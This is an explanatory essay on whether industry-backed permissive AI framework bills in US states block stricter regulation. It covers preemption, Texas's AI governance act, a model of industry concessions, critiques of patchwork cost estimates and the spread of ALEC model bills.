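# Permissive AI framework bills and whether they keep stricter rules out

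## What is a permissive framework bill, and how could it block a stricter one?

A permissive framework bill sets general rules for a technology while leaving most existing uses legal and enforcement light. In the United States, such bills have covered facial recognition, consumer privacy and artificial intelligence, often under titles that promise "responsible" use. Companies that sell the technology have written or backed a number of them. Critics argue that passing such a law prevents a stricter one from being enacted. Supporters say it addresses real harms without stifling useful products, and that companies can follow one mild rule nationwide more easily than fifty different ones. Judging between these views requires knowing how legislatures, especially state legislatures, pass and repeal laws.

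Every state legislature except Nebraska's has two chambers. A member introduces a bill, a committee considers it, both chambers pass the same text, and the governor signs or vetoes it. Legislators have limited time to do this. Most states work in two-year sessions, as the tracking firm MultiState explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, while Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only every other year. Most bills fail. According to a count cited by the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank, 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025 became law, and only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. Trackers disagree on what counts as an AI law, and Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, put the 2025 total at 159, with another 109 by 1 July 2026.

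Congress could replace much of this with a single national rule, but so far has not. In 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who moved to strike the ban, argued that states must be free to protect children until Congress did so itself. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described consensus as "elusive" in September 2026, with President Trump opposed to regulation. Democrats won both chambers that November, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI law they write must survive a presidential veto. Londono welcomes this as an opening for light rules.

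A model bill is a text written for introduction in many states. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that brings state legislators together with companies, finished one for AI in August 2024. It would let a company apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which would lighten state rules for a set time and a set number of users. The Cato Institute sees the model bill's influence in several state efforts. The term "template" is broader and covers any bill or enacted law whose structure and wording other states copy, whoever wrote it. One example is Virginia's 2021 privacy law, which began as an Amazon lobbyist's draft.

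### How to tell how permissive a bill is

Titles are a poor guide, because strict and mild bills share a vocabulary. Seven questions do better.

- **Coverage.** Does the bill bind every company that builds or uses the technology, only the largest ones, or mainly government agencies?
- **Prohibitions.** What does it forbid outright, as opposed to requiring companies to disclose or document it?
- **Enforcement.** Who can bring a case? A private right of action lets a harmed person sue without waiting for the government. The usual alternative leaves enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, alone.
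- **Cure.** Is there a right to cure, a period in which a company may fix a violation and escape any penalty?
- **Penalties.** Are they large enough to matter to the companies that would pay them?
- **Exemptions.** Whom does the bill let off, and on what terms? A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. A regulatory sandbox is a programme that relaxes rules for approved companies while they test a product under supervision.
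- **Override.** Does the bill cancel the rules of other governments?

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, is a good example. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* covers anyone who does business in the state or who develops or deploys an AI system there, but its prohibitions are much narrower because most of them depend on intent. A company may not deploy AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one protected group, does not by itself prove that intent. If an employer's hiring software turns away far more older applicants, the employer breaks this act only if the state can show that it intended that result, though other discrimination laws still apply. The ban on social scoring applies only to government bodies. Government bodies must also tell people when they are dealing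 with an AI system, and health-care providers have a similar duty, but other private companies do not.

Only the attorney general can sue under the act, which rules out private suits. For comparison, Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) notes that some states let victims of fake sexual images sue, while the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 does not. In Texas the attorney general must also give written notice and wait 60 days before suing. A company that fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies pays no penalty. Otherwise, it faces penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

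The safe harbour covers a company that discovers its own violation through internal review, if it substantially follows a recognised risk-management framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Banks with federal deposit insurance satisfy the discrimination rule by obeying banking law, and insurers already subject to their own discrimination statutes are exempt from it. Companies in the sandbox may test a system without the licence that Texas would otherwise require, but the act's core prohibitions still apply to them. The act also cancels every city and county rule on the use of AI.

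The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* called the Texas bill "business friendly", with fewer and much narrower duties than Colorado's 2024 AI act. Colorado's act set out to regulate high-risk AI systems, which make or strongly influence decisions about jobs, credit, housing, health care and the like. But the Texas act does ban AI systems designed to encourage suicide or crime, and a company with many incurable violations could owe large penalties.

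There is also a case for the bill's lenient parts. A cure period may get a fault fixed sooner than a lawsuit would, and a small firm can break a new rule without knowing it. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes a report on the 2026 sessions by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, which warns that broad definitions and expansive liability have unintended costs for consumers as well as businesses. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), written on behalf of start-ups, identifies inconsistency between states as the main burden, because a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of duties. That complaint supports uniform rules, whether strict or lenient.

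### Preemption and forestalling

A weak law can block a stronger one legally or politically. The legal route is preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides a lower one's rules. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, which Congress writes into a statute, from implied preemption, which courts infer from the statute's structure and purpose.

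How much a federal law blocks depends on whether it sets a floor, which lets other governments add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, states must meet federal pollution standards but may set stricter ones, and have done so, according to the public-health law group ChangeLab Solutions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would set a ceiling on state rules about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, while leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. A statute can set a ceiling without using the word. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) lists cases in which the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a state rule because Congress had meant to set a regulatory ceiling.

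A weak law legally blocks all stricter rules if it sets a ceiling, but none if it sets only a floor. States can limit their own cities and counties in a similar way, which is why a single section of the Texas act could override local AI rules.

A state legislature can restrict its local governments, but it cannot use an ordinary statute to stop itself from passing a stricter one later. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, write that the Supreme Court treats the bar on binding later legislatures as a constitutional axiom, though they dispute its merits. In 2000, South Carolina's legislature took the Confederate flag down from the capitol and, as part of the bargain, barred the state and its local governments from removing certain monuments or renaming certain public places. The law also required a two-thirds vote of each chamber to change it. In *Pinckney v. Peeler* (2021),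 the state's supreme court struck down the two-thirds requirement but upheld the limits on local governments, as Sanders (2021) reports in *State Con Law Case of the Week*.

Only measures that voters approve can limit what later legislatures do. A constitutional amendment binds them, and some states restrict how legislators may change a statute that voters passed by ballot initiative. Permissive framework bills are rarely either of these, so later legislatures can usually change them. Legislators can also weaken strict laws, as Colorado's did when they cut back their own 2024 AI act two years later.

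A stricter bill needs as many votes after a weak law passes as it did before. But the weak law can change how many legislators want to vote for the stricter bill, and whether it comes to a vote at all. This political effect is forestalling. Levinson and Sachs, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, argue that political actors who want to entrench a policy don't need formally unrepealable laws, and Sanders likewise attributes the survival of many statutes to inertia and lobbying.

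A permissive law can block a stricter one by reducing demand for it. Once a law on AI exists, its sponsors can tell voters that they have acted. Legislators who wanted some law but cared little about the details are satisfied, and those who wanted more lose their allies. The legislative calendar can also delay a stricter bill. The Texas legislature sits for 140 days in odd-numbered years, so a subject it dealt with in 2025 would not normally come back before January 2027, and would then have to compete with everything else that had waited two years for a hearing. Even a pending permissive bill may block a stricter one, if a committee chair holds back the stricter bill to see what happens to the permissive one.

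The other way a permissive bill can block a stricter one is by becoming the text that later bills start from. Legislators seldom draft from scratch. By July 2026, states had enacted 14 laws that year on companion chatbots, AI programs that play the part of a friend or partner, and Brennen found that most built on two laws California and New York had passed the year before. When the first text is weak, those who want stricter rules must justify each departure from it. But copying can also lead to a stricter rule. Illinois legislators took the New York and California approach to frontier models, the most capable general AI models (California's version is SB 53), and added a yearly audit by outsiders.

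### The missing comparison

A weak law blocks a stricter one only if the stricter one would otherwise have passed, and nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened. This matters because many bills fail anyway. Suppose ten states each enact a weak law, and each then considers one stricter bill with a 12 percent chance of passing, the average for AI bills in 2025. If the weak laws had no effect, the chance that all ten stricter bills would fail is 0.88 to the tenth power, or about 28 percent. Bills that put heavy duties on companies probably have worse odds than average, so ten failures in a row would be even less surprising.

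Comparing states that passed weak laws with states that did not is of limited use, because the two groups already differed before the laws passed. A legislature may choose a mild bill because it lacks the votes for a strict one, in which case the mild law did not block anything. Or companies may promote a mild bill in states where a strict one is about to pass. The damage could then be large even if those states end up looking no laxer than their neighbours.

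Texas shows why it is hard to tell whether a permissive bill blocked a stricter one. Representative Giovanni Capriglione first proposed regulating high-risk systems along European lines, then in March 2025 filed a much milder version, which became the act described above. The milder version may have displaced a stricter law that Texas would otherwise have passed. But the first version might have failed anyway, since a veto can stop a strict bill whether or not a milder one exists. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill that year, and Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that lawmakers in several states had retreated from broad AI bills after governors vetoed or derailed them as too onerous.

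It is also unclear whether federal pressure has kept states from passing AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. Brennen concludes only that the pressure "may have" held some states back, because the states that passed none did not differ in any obvious way from the others by party or by the money at stake.

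Some evidence that a permissive bill blocked a stricter one is stronger than a count of failed bills. A stricter bill that had already passed one chamber, or that the governor had promised to sign, had a real chance of becoming law, unlike one that never got a hearing. It also helps if legislators who had backed the stricter bill dropped their support and gave the milder bill as their reason. The same legislature's next few sessions matter too, because a weak law that legislators strengthen two years later delayed the stricter rule at most.

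## Why would a company ask to be regulated?

A company facing a strict law can fight it, or it can offer the public something milder and hope that demand for the strict law fades. The milder offer also costs money, so it is worthwhile only under certain conditions. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) uses a model to work out those conditions for an industry that limits its own pollution so that the public will not bother to demand a law. The same reasoning applies to a company that backs a permissive framework bill.

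### The price of calling off a campaign

In the model, the industry first chooses how much to clean up. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which would require people to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they campaign, the industry lobbies back and the government settles on a rule. The industry foresees this, so it looks for the smallest concession that would make a campaign no longer worth the effort.

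Some invented numbers illustrate the calculation. Suppose a strict law is worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it costs 40 and succeeds with probability 0.6. With no law in place, the public can expect 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20 from campaigning. Now suppose the industry gets a weak law passed that is worth x. The public keeps x even if its campaign fails, so winning would add only 100 − x, and a campaign is no longer worthwhile once

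(100 − x) × 0.6 ≤ 40.

A weak law worth about 33 to the public is enough to end the campaign, and it leaves the public better off than campaigning, which has an expected value of 20. If a campaign costs only 10, the weak law has to be worth about 83 to end it.

The industry will not always concede that much. If it loses exactly what the public gains from each law, it loses 60 on average by fighting a campaign, so it would concede 33 but would rather fight than concede 83. If a campaign costs the public more than 60, nobody will start one and the industry need not offer anything. With these numbers, concessions make sense only when a campaign costs the public between 24 and 60, which means that the public can organise but finds it hard.

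So far the weak law has not affected the odds of winning a strict one. Suppose instead that it cuts them from 0.6 to 0.3. A campaign for the strict law then has an expected gain of at most 30 and costs 40, so it is not worth running. Even a weak law that is worth nothing is enough to prevent the campaign, and the public then gets nothing instead of an expected net gain of 20.

| Cost of a campaign | Chance of winning after the weak law | Weak law needed to end the campaign | Public's expected gain from a campaign with no weak law |
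|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 33 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 83 | 50 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 67 | 50 |

If a concession meets part of the public's demand without changing the odds of the next law passing, the industry has to give the public more than it could expect from a fight. Maxwell and colleagues likewise found conditions under which self-regulation leaves both sides better off, once the cost of lobbying is counted. If the concession makes the next law harder to pass, the industry can give much less, though the last line of the table shows that a public that can organise cheaply may still do well.

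A weak state law and a federal ceiling look alike from outside, since in both cases a weak law passes and the campaign for stricter rules ends. But a weak state law can lower the campaign's chance of success only through politics, while a federal ceiling cuts a state campaign's chance almost to zero, however weak the federal standard is.

The illustration also assumes that people can judge what a weak law is worth. If they think it is worth 33 but light enforcement makes it worth 5, the campaign still ends and they get 5. "The public" is really a few organised groups that pay for campaigns on behalf of everyone else. A concession that satisfies those groups, or the legislators whose votes they need, may be worth little to other people.

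Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in US states. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, since a public that already has such groups can organise more easily. Companies cut their releases more where the threat was greater, as the theory predicts. But people who join conservation groups can also put pressure on companies as customers and neighbours. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions another possible explanation, that pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, so cleaning up saves money. The test also does not show the second half of the argument, that the companies' concessions kept a law from passing.

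Campaigners can also keep pushing after a company's first offer. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a company, a regulator and activists who can organise a boycott. In their model, the company restrains itself to avoid public rules, while the activists start and continue boycotts to make such rules more likely.

### Do concessions reduce demand for strict rules?

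Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this part of the argument directly in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, where "preempt" means forestall, not legally override. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental regulation, to measure how each responded to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to limit the harm they do. The conservation organisation Audubon helped them study the activists.

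Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules, most strongly when every company in an industry joined. Because these were experiments, they avoid the problem of comparing states that already differed. But they recorded only how people reacted to a programme, and a bill can pass despite some loss of enthusiasm or fail for unrelated reasons. The results also fit both versions of the illustration. People may have felt that the programme gave them enough, or concluded that a strict law had become less likely.

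A weak statute might reduce demand for stricter rules even more than a voluntary programme does. It binds every company it covers, much like the condition in which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. It is also harder to abandon than a promise, and legislators can take credit for it. But campaigners can seek to amend a statute, and an attorney general who enforces it may discover where it falls short. The experiments therefore make it plausible that a weak statute can forestall stricter rules, although they do not show how large the effect is or how long it lasts. Answering those questions requires studying what happens after weak laws pass.

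### Reasons that have nothing to do with a stricter bill

A company may want a law even when no stricter one is in prospect, partly for legal certainty. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) lists many general laws that already apply to AI, including those on civil rights, unfair business practices and defective products. A company that sells hiring software may not know how a court will apply an old discrimination statute to it. A new law with a safe harbour, like the one in Texas, sets out steps the company can take to avoid liability. The public also benefits if those steps prevent harm, but if they are too easy, the company gets legal protection for little effort.

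A company might also ask for regulation to win customers' trust, because it can break its own promise more easily than it can ignore a law. Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, a study for California's attorney general, cite a survey in which 90 percent of respondents wanted control over what personal information was available about them. Yet they note that most consumers keep using free services that make money from that information. Malhotra, in a summary published by Stanford GSB (2019), points to evidence that consumers are sensitive to price and care little about corporate responsibility. If so, winning customers is a weaker reason to ask for regulation than companies might think.

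Regulation can also hurt a company's rivals. Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022) observe in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* that compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, and that large firms are more likely to have experts on staff and to comply with foreign privacy laws already. In a survey cited by Roland-Holst and colleagues, 83 percent of companies subject to Europe's privacy law expected to reuse some of their compliance work in California.

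Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, shows how the burden can differ between firms. California's official estimate for a newer rule on risk assessments assumed 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. A firm that hired an outside consultant at $148 an hour would pay $17,760. But the wish to burden rivals explains support for demanding rules better than support for mild ones, because a law with light duties does little damage to rivals and many laws exempt small firms. California's privacy law, for example, initially covered only businesses with more than $25 million in revenue or with large or lucrative dealings in personal data.

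### What would fifty different laws cost?

The public-interest case for a common rule starts with the burden that separate state laws put on companies with customers in every state. Castro and colleagues point out that even similar laws can differ in their definitions or scope, so companies must pay lawyers and engineers to check each one. Some of this work protects nobody, and the money could have gone into better products or lower prices. Consumers also get longer privacy notices, and their rights depend on where they live.

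Frazier and Thierer argue that Congress has often overridden state rules to protect a national market. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating the prices, routes or services of airlines that operate between states. Their other examples support different policies. For medicines and medical devices, Congress replaced differing state requirements with federal safety standards. In the 1990s, it limited state rules on telecommunications and state taxes on internet commerce without creating a new regime to replace them. A company can cite either kind of precedent to argue for uniform rules, but only the medical one gives the public a specific federal safeguard in return.

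Castro and colleagues, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, estimated that fifty differing state privacy laws would cost businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. These figures count only what each state's law costs businesses in other states. Small businesses would bear $20 billion to $23 billion of the yearly cost.

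To reach these figures, they counted the privacy restrictions that each state had passed since 2003. They added the restrictions of every other state, giving more weight to states with a large share of the national market in consumer products, consumer finance and advertising. They multiplied the result by a measure of how much each industry relies on data, based on its software spending per worker. They then used a regression to compare this index with industry profits, and found that each additional unit was associated with profits about 0.39 percent lower. Finally, they projected the costs over 15 years, assuming that states would adopt privacy laws as quickly as they had adopted data breach laws, and that each law would be of high, medium or low strictness.

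The main weakness is that the index counts restrictions whether or not they conflict, so it does not measure inconsistency. If all fifty states passed the same law word for word, the model would still estimate large out-of-state costs, although companies would have only one set of rules to learn. The model also gives Virginia's law, which other states have copied as a business-friendly template, the same top strictness rating as California's. The regression controls for the year, the industry and the size of a state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states. If profits were lower in states with many privacy laws for some unrelated reason, the model could wrongly attribute the difference to the laws.

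The paper's check on its own result also fails. It estimates that California's 2018 privacy law costs businesses in the state $46 billion a year, and cites as support an official study that it says put the cost at $55 billion annually. But that study, by Roland-Holst and colleagues, gave $55 billion as the total cost of initial compliance, and described it as a "back of the envelope" figure and an upper bound. The study applied survey answers from firms with at least 500 employees to much smaller ones, and assumed that three-quarters of all California businesses would have to comply. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, which argue that the study understated the law's costs, also treat the $55 billion as an upfront cost.

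Over ten years, ITIF's figure is $460 billion. The official study's upper figures total about $71 billion, including up to $16.5 billion for the regulations that implement the law. ITIF's estimate also covers lost productivity, which may explain part of the gap, but a one-off cost cannot confirm a yearly cost of similar size. The official study also valued the personal information that the law protects at more than $20 billion a year, although consumers get the full benefit only if they use their new rights. ITIF's total excludes such benefits.

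Much of the cost that ITIF attributes to a patchwork would remain under a strict national law. ITIF's *Maintaining a Light-Touch Approach to Data Protection in the United States* (2022) cites an earlier estimate that a federal law modelled on the European or Californian one would cost about $122 billion a year, far more than a narrower law. In ITIF's fifty-state scenario, the total cost reaches $239 billion a year by the fifteenth year. The two estimates use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a single strict law would save about half of the patchwork's cost. Most of the remaining savings would come from making that law milder.

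ITIF also has supporters with a stake in the answer. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The list is current and does not show who paid for the 2022 estimate. This funding is a reason to check the method closely, but the estimate would have the same problems whoever paid for it.

Estimates for AI laws mix up strictness and inconsistency in the same way. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, warned that state regulation could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in national output by 2030. They extended a projection for Colorado's 2024 AI act to the whole country, so the figures estimate the effect of one strict rule applied everywhere, without a patchwork. Colorado has since weakened the act. They also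 reported that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. That is better evidence that inconsistency troubles firms, but it does not show how much inconsistency would cost them.

Even careful estimates of compliance costs vary widely. Rinehart, who thinks official figures are often too low, calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". For California's newer rule on automated decisions, he calculates a ten-year cost of between $18 billion and $210 billion, depending on how many businesses must comply and what they pay for labour. A representative of The App Association, a trade group that opposes a patchwork of laws, conceded in an article by S&P Global that the full economic impact of differing AI laws "remains uncertain". The burden on small firms with customers in many states is real, but nobody has measured it well enough to say how much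 uniform rules alone would save.

States can also reduce the differences between their laws without Congress. The Buckeye Institute's *A Federalism Opportunity in A Congressional Failure* (2023) recommends that they sign agreements with one another or copy one dominant model. On privacy, for example, 20 states had comprehensive laws by January 2026, and most followed Virginia's approach, according to Crenshaw (2026). State AI laws may not form a patchwork either, according to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026).

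Privacy advocates see a danger in this kind of agreement. In its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center attributed the similarity of state privacy laws to the influence of large technology companies. It told Congress that weak federal rules combined with broad preemption would be worse than no federal privacy law.

A company that promotes the same mild bill in every state may want uniformity, weak rules or both. OpenAI, for example, has called for harmonised AI rules. If a company mainly wants uniformity, it should be willing to accept a fairly strict rule that applies everywhere, and it has reason to promote a common text even where no strict bill is pending. If it mainly wants to placate campaigners for stricter rules, it should focus on states where a strict bill could pass, and lose interest once that threat has gone.

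## How do model bills travel between statehouses, and how often do they become law?

A company that wants the same mild law in many states needs a text and, in each state, a legislator willing to introduce it. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) helps companies find both. Conservative activists founded it in 1973 to promote pro-business laws. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) describes how it works. Legislators and company representatives sit on task forces together, each covering a field such as taxation or criminal justice. A task force writes and approves a model bill, and after ALEC's board also approves it, ALEC distributes it at meetings, in publications and on its website. ALEC also answers legislators' research questions and provides witnesses to support its bills at hearings.

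In 2014 ALEC reported about 2,000 legislators as members, most of them Republicans. Democracy Forward (2025), a legal group that opposes ALEC, still gives that number. Legislators paid $50 a year in 2014. Most of ALEC's money came from companies and other private members, which paid $7,000 to $25,000 in dues and up to $50,000 more to sponsor an event. Hertel-Fernandez cites a New York Times report that corporate members sometimes killed draft bills that most of the legislators preferred.

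Trade associations often work through ALEC. When cities began requiring paid sick leave, the National Restaurant Association joined with ALEC to distribute a model bill that would override such rules. Other industry groups lobby statehouses directly, as the State Privacy and Security Coalition does on privacy. Model bills also come from advocacy groups, including Americans United for Life, which opposes abortion, and the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank in Arizona. On the left, the State Innovation Exchange could expect up to $10 million a year from donors, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Why U.S. Conservatives Shape Legislation across the Fifty States* (2015), but its allies had little presence in the South, the Midwest and the inner West.

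Some model bills come from organizations the states themselves support. The states appoint lawyers to the Uniform Law Commission, which has drafted laws for all of them since 1892, especially in fields such as commercial law. The bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures mainly does research and tracks bills. Legislators also share drafts with one another, as a working group of state lawmakers has done on AI.

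### From task force to statute

ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act is an example of the route a model bill can take. USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, traced it in a 2019 investigation. People with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, can claim money from special trusts and can also sue companies whose products may have made them ill. The model bill requires them to claim from a trust before they sue. That can take months, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Their families can still sue, but for far less money.

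In Colorado, a group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits urged state senator Jerry Sonnenberg to introduce the bill, and insurance companies backed it. Sonnenberg told a hearing in 2017 that he had not written it and relied on "my experts" to explain it. One of those experts, the lawyer Mark Behrens, co-chaired ALEC's civil justice task force and was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. Behrens testified for the bill in at least 13 states, arguing that it protected innocent companies from paying for harm they had not caused. Sonnenberg said later that he had not known about the Chamber's role. Colorado's legislature rejected the bill in 2017 and 2018. By then, legislators had introduced it in at least 32 states, and 12 states had made it law.

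Reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of model bills. Half said they knew they had sponsored one. Another 20 did not know where their bill came from or said they had written at least part of it. Thomas Murt of Pennsylvania had put his name to 72 copied bills, more than any other legislator, but was the main sponsor of only one. The bills came from groups on the left and the right. Members of Pennsylvania's House recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out both the bill's wording and its author.

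State laws based on a model bill can also put pressure on Congress. The Goldwater Institute promoted "Right to Try" laws, which let terminally ill patients seek experimental drugs, partly to create that pressure. Forty-one states passed one, and Congress followed with its own version in 2018.

Other model bills preempt, or override, local rules. The investigation found that the groups behind model bills increasingly wrote ones that stop cities and counties from raising the minimum wage, banning plastic bags or restricting short-term rentals. Some had mild titles, such as "uniform minimum wage" laws. Public opposition can stop these bills. After an outcry, the Goldwater Institute gave up promoting bills that barred local licensing of occupations.

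### How many copied bills become law?

The 2019 investigation compared nearly a million bills with known model texts. It found that, over about eight years, legislators introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from these texts, and more than 2,100 of them became law. Over 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry, but others taxed sugary drinks, made it easier for members of the military to vote or raised penalties for human trafficking.

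In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin studied a narrower set of model bills over a longer period. They digitised nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from one business lobbying group and trained software to recognise bills that shared the proposals' wording or underlying ideas.

| Count | Period | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
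| ALEC's own count, reported by Hertel-Fernandez | 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| One business group's proposals, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | 1995–2013 | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| Model bills of all kinds, Center for Public Integrity and partners | 2010–2018 | at least 10,000 | more than 2,100 | about 21% |
| ALEC's model bills, cited by Democracy Forward | 2010–2018 | 2,900 | more than 600 | about 21% |

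Most copied bills fail, as most bills do. They passed at slightly higher rates than the 12 percent of AI bills that became law in 2025, but the periods and subjects differ too much for a meaningful comparison. The share of bills that become law also understates how far a text can spread, because supporters can reintroduce a bill after it fails. The asbestos bill, for example, became law in 12 of the 32 states where legislators introduced it, or 38 percent.

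These counts don't show whether having a model text helps a policy pass, but *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) offers some evidence. It followed 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014, and found that a state was more likely to adopt a policy in a given year if an interest group or similar organisation had written a model bill for it. But the study included only policies that had already spread to many states, so it left out model bills that didn't spread. Organisations may also write model bills for policies that are already popular.

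### What shared wording can prove

Researchers detect copying with methods borrowed from plagiarism detection and biology. The simplest is to look for identical strings of words. The 2019 investigation used this method and missed bills that reworded a model bill's idea, so its count of copied bills is probably too low.

Another method, cosine similarity, compares how often each word occurs in two texts:

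similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A and B are lists of word counts, one for each text. The top of the fraction multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the length of the texts. The score is 1 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. The method ignores word order, so "The state may override a city" and "A city may override the state" score 1, although they mean opposite things.

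*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) uses a method that biologists developed to match genetic sequences and that takes account of word order. It lines up two texts, adds points for each matching word, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and finds the passages with the highest score. It can therefore recognise a copied passage even if someone has changed a few words. Because the method is slow, Linder and colleagues first picked out the 500 most similar bills for each of about 500,000 state bills, then compared only those.

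Text-matching software also picks up legal boilerplate. For example, a bill in Alaska and another in North Carolina both say that part of the state's law "is amended by adding" a new article, and both then name a "compact for a balanced budget". The software matches the whole passage, but only the last few words are evidence of a shared policy. Definitions cause a similar problem, since most opioid bills include a standard definition of opioids, according to the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory*.

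Paraphrase is harder to catch, but newer software can compare sentences by meaning. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) examined the advice that states give schools about AI, counting identical phrases of five, eight and ten words and, separately, sentences with nearly the same meaning. It found passages that West Virginia's and Utah's guidance shared with a template from TeachAI, an education initiative. Such a match does not show which text came first.

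In *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, Garrett and Jansa (2015) investigated whether states were copying interest groups or each other, using laws that restrict insurance coverage of abortion and laws that widen the right to use force in self-defence. They linked each state's law to the earlier text it most resembled, whether another state's law or a group's model bill. For both policies, the interest group's model bill was the most central text in the network of these links, which suggests that states drew on it more than on any one state's law.

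Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law more likely took its wording from ALEC's model bill than from the similar law Florida passed in 2005, before ALEC wrote its model. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) reports a similarity score of 0.948 between Oklahoma's law and ALEC's model. Hansen and colleagues, using the same measure, scored the Oklahoma and Florida laws at 0.88. But Oklahoma's legislators may have wanted such a law anyway and used ALEC's text to save time.

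To show that a model bill changed the outcome, researchers need evidence from outside the text, such as emails between lobbyists and the bill's drafters. Such evidence is often unavailable. More than half of the states keep their drafting files confidential, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

### Do short sessions and small staffs explain copying?

The usual explanation for why state legislators copy bills is that many lack the time and help to write their own. In 17 states, the average legislator spends the equivalent of half a full-time job on legislative work, earns about $16,000 a year and has one staff member, according to Good Authority's *ALEC has tremendous influence in state legislatures. Here's why*.

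Hertel-Fernandez tested the idea by combining a 1995 survey of state legislators with a leaked scorecard that listed 231 state laws based on ALEC's model bills that year. The median state had passed three ALEC bills. His statistical model predicts 14 where legislators spent the least time on policy compared with campaigning and helping constituents, and about two where they spent the most. It also predicts eight in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. States that spent less on their legislatures also passed more ALEC bills.

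He found a similar pattern among 1,236 legislators in ten states. ALEC texts made up a predicted 17 percent of the bills sponsored by legislators with no committee leadership post, and 7 percent for those with three or more. Leaders usually have more staff and expertise. The difference was largest among the most conservative legislators, at 35 percent for those without a post and 10 percent for those with at least three, and it was close to zero among the most liberal. A lack of staff and expertise therefore seems to matter mainly when a legislator already agrees with ALEC's policies.

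ALEC compiled the scorecard, which covers a single year. Hertel-Fernandez checked the listed proposals in ten states and matched nearly all of them to real laws, so ALEC probably did not exaggerate much. The larger problem, as he acknowledges, is that the figures do not show what the same legislators would have done with more staff.

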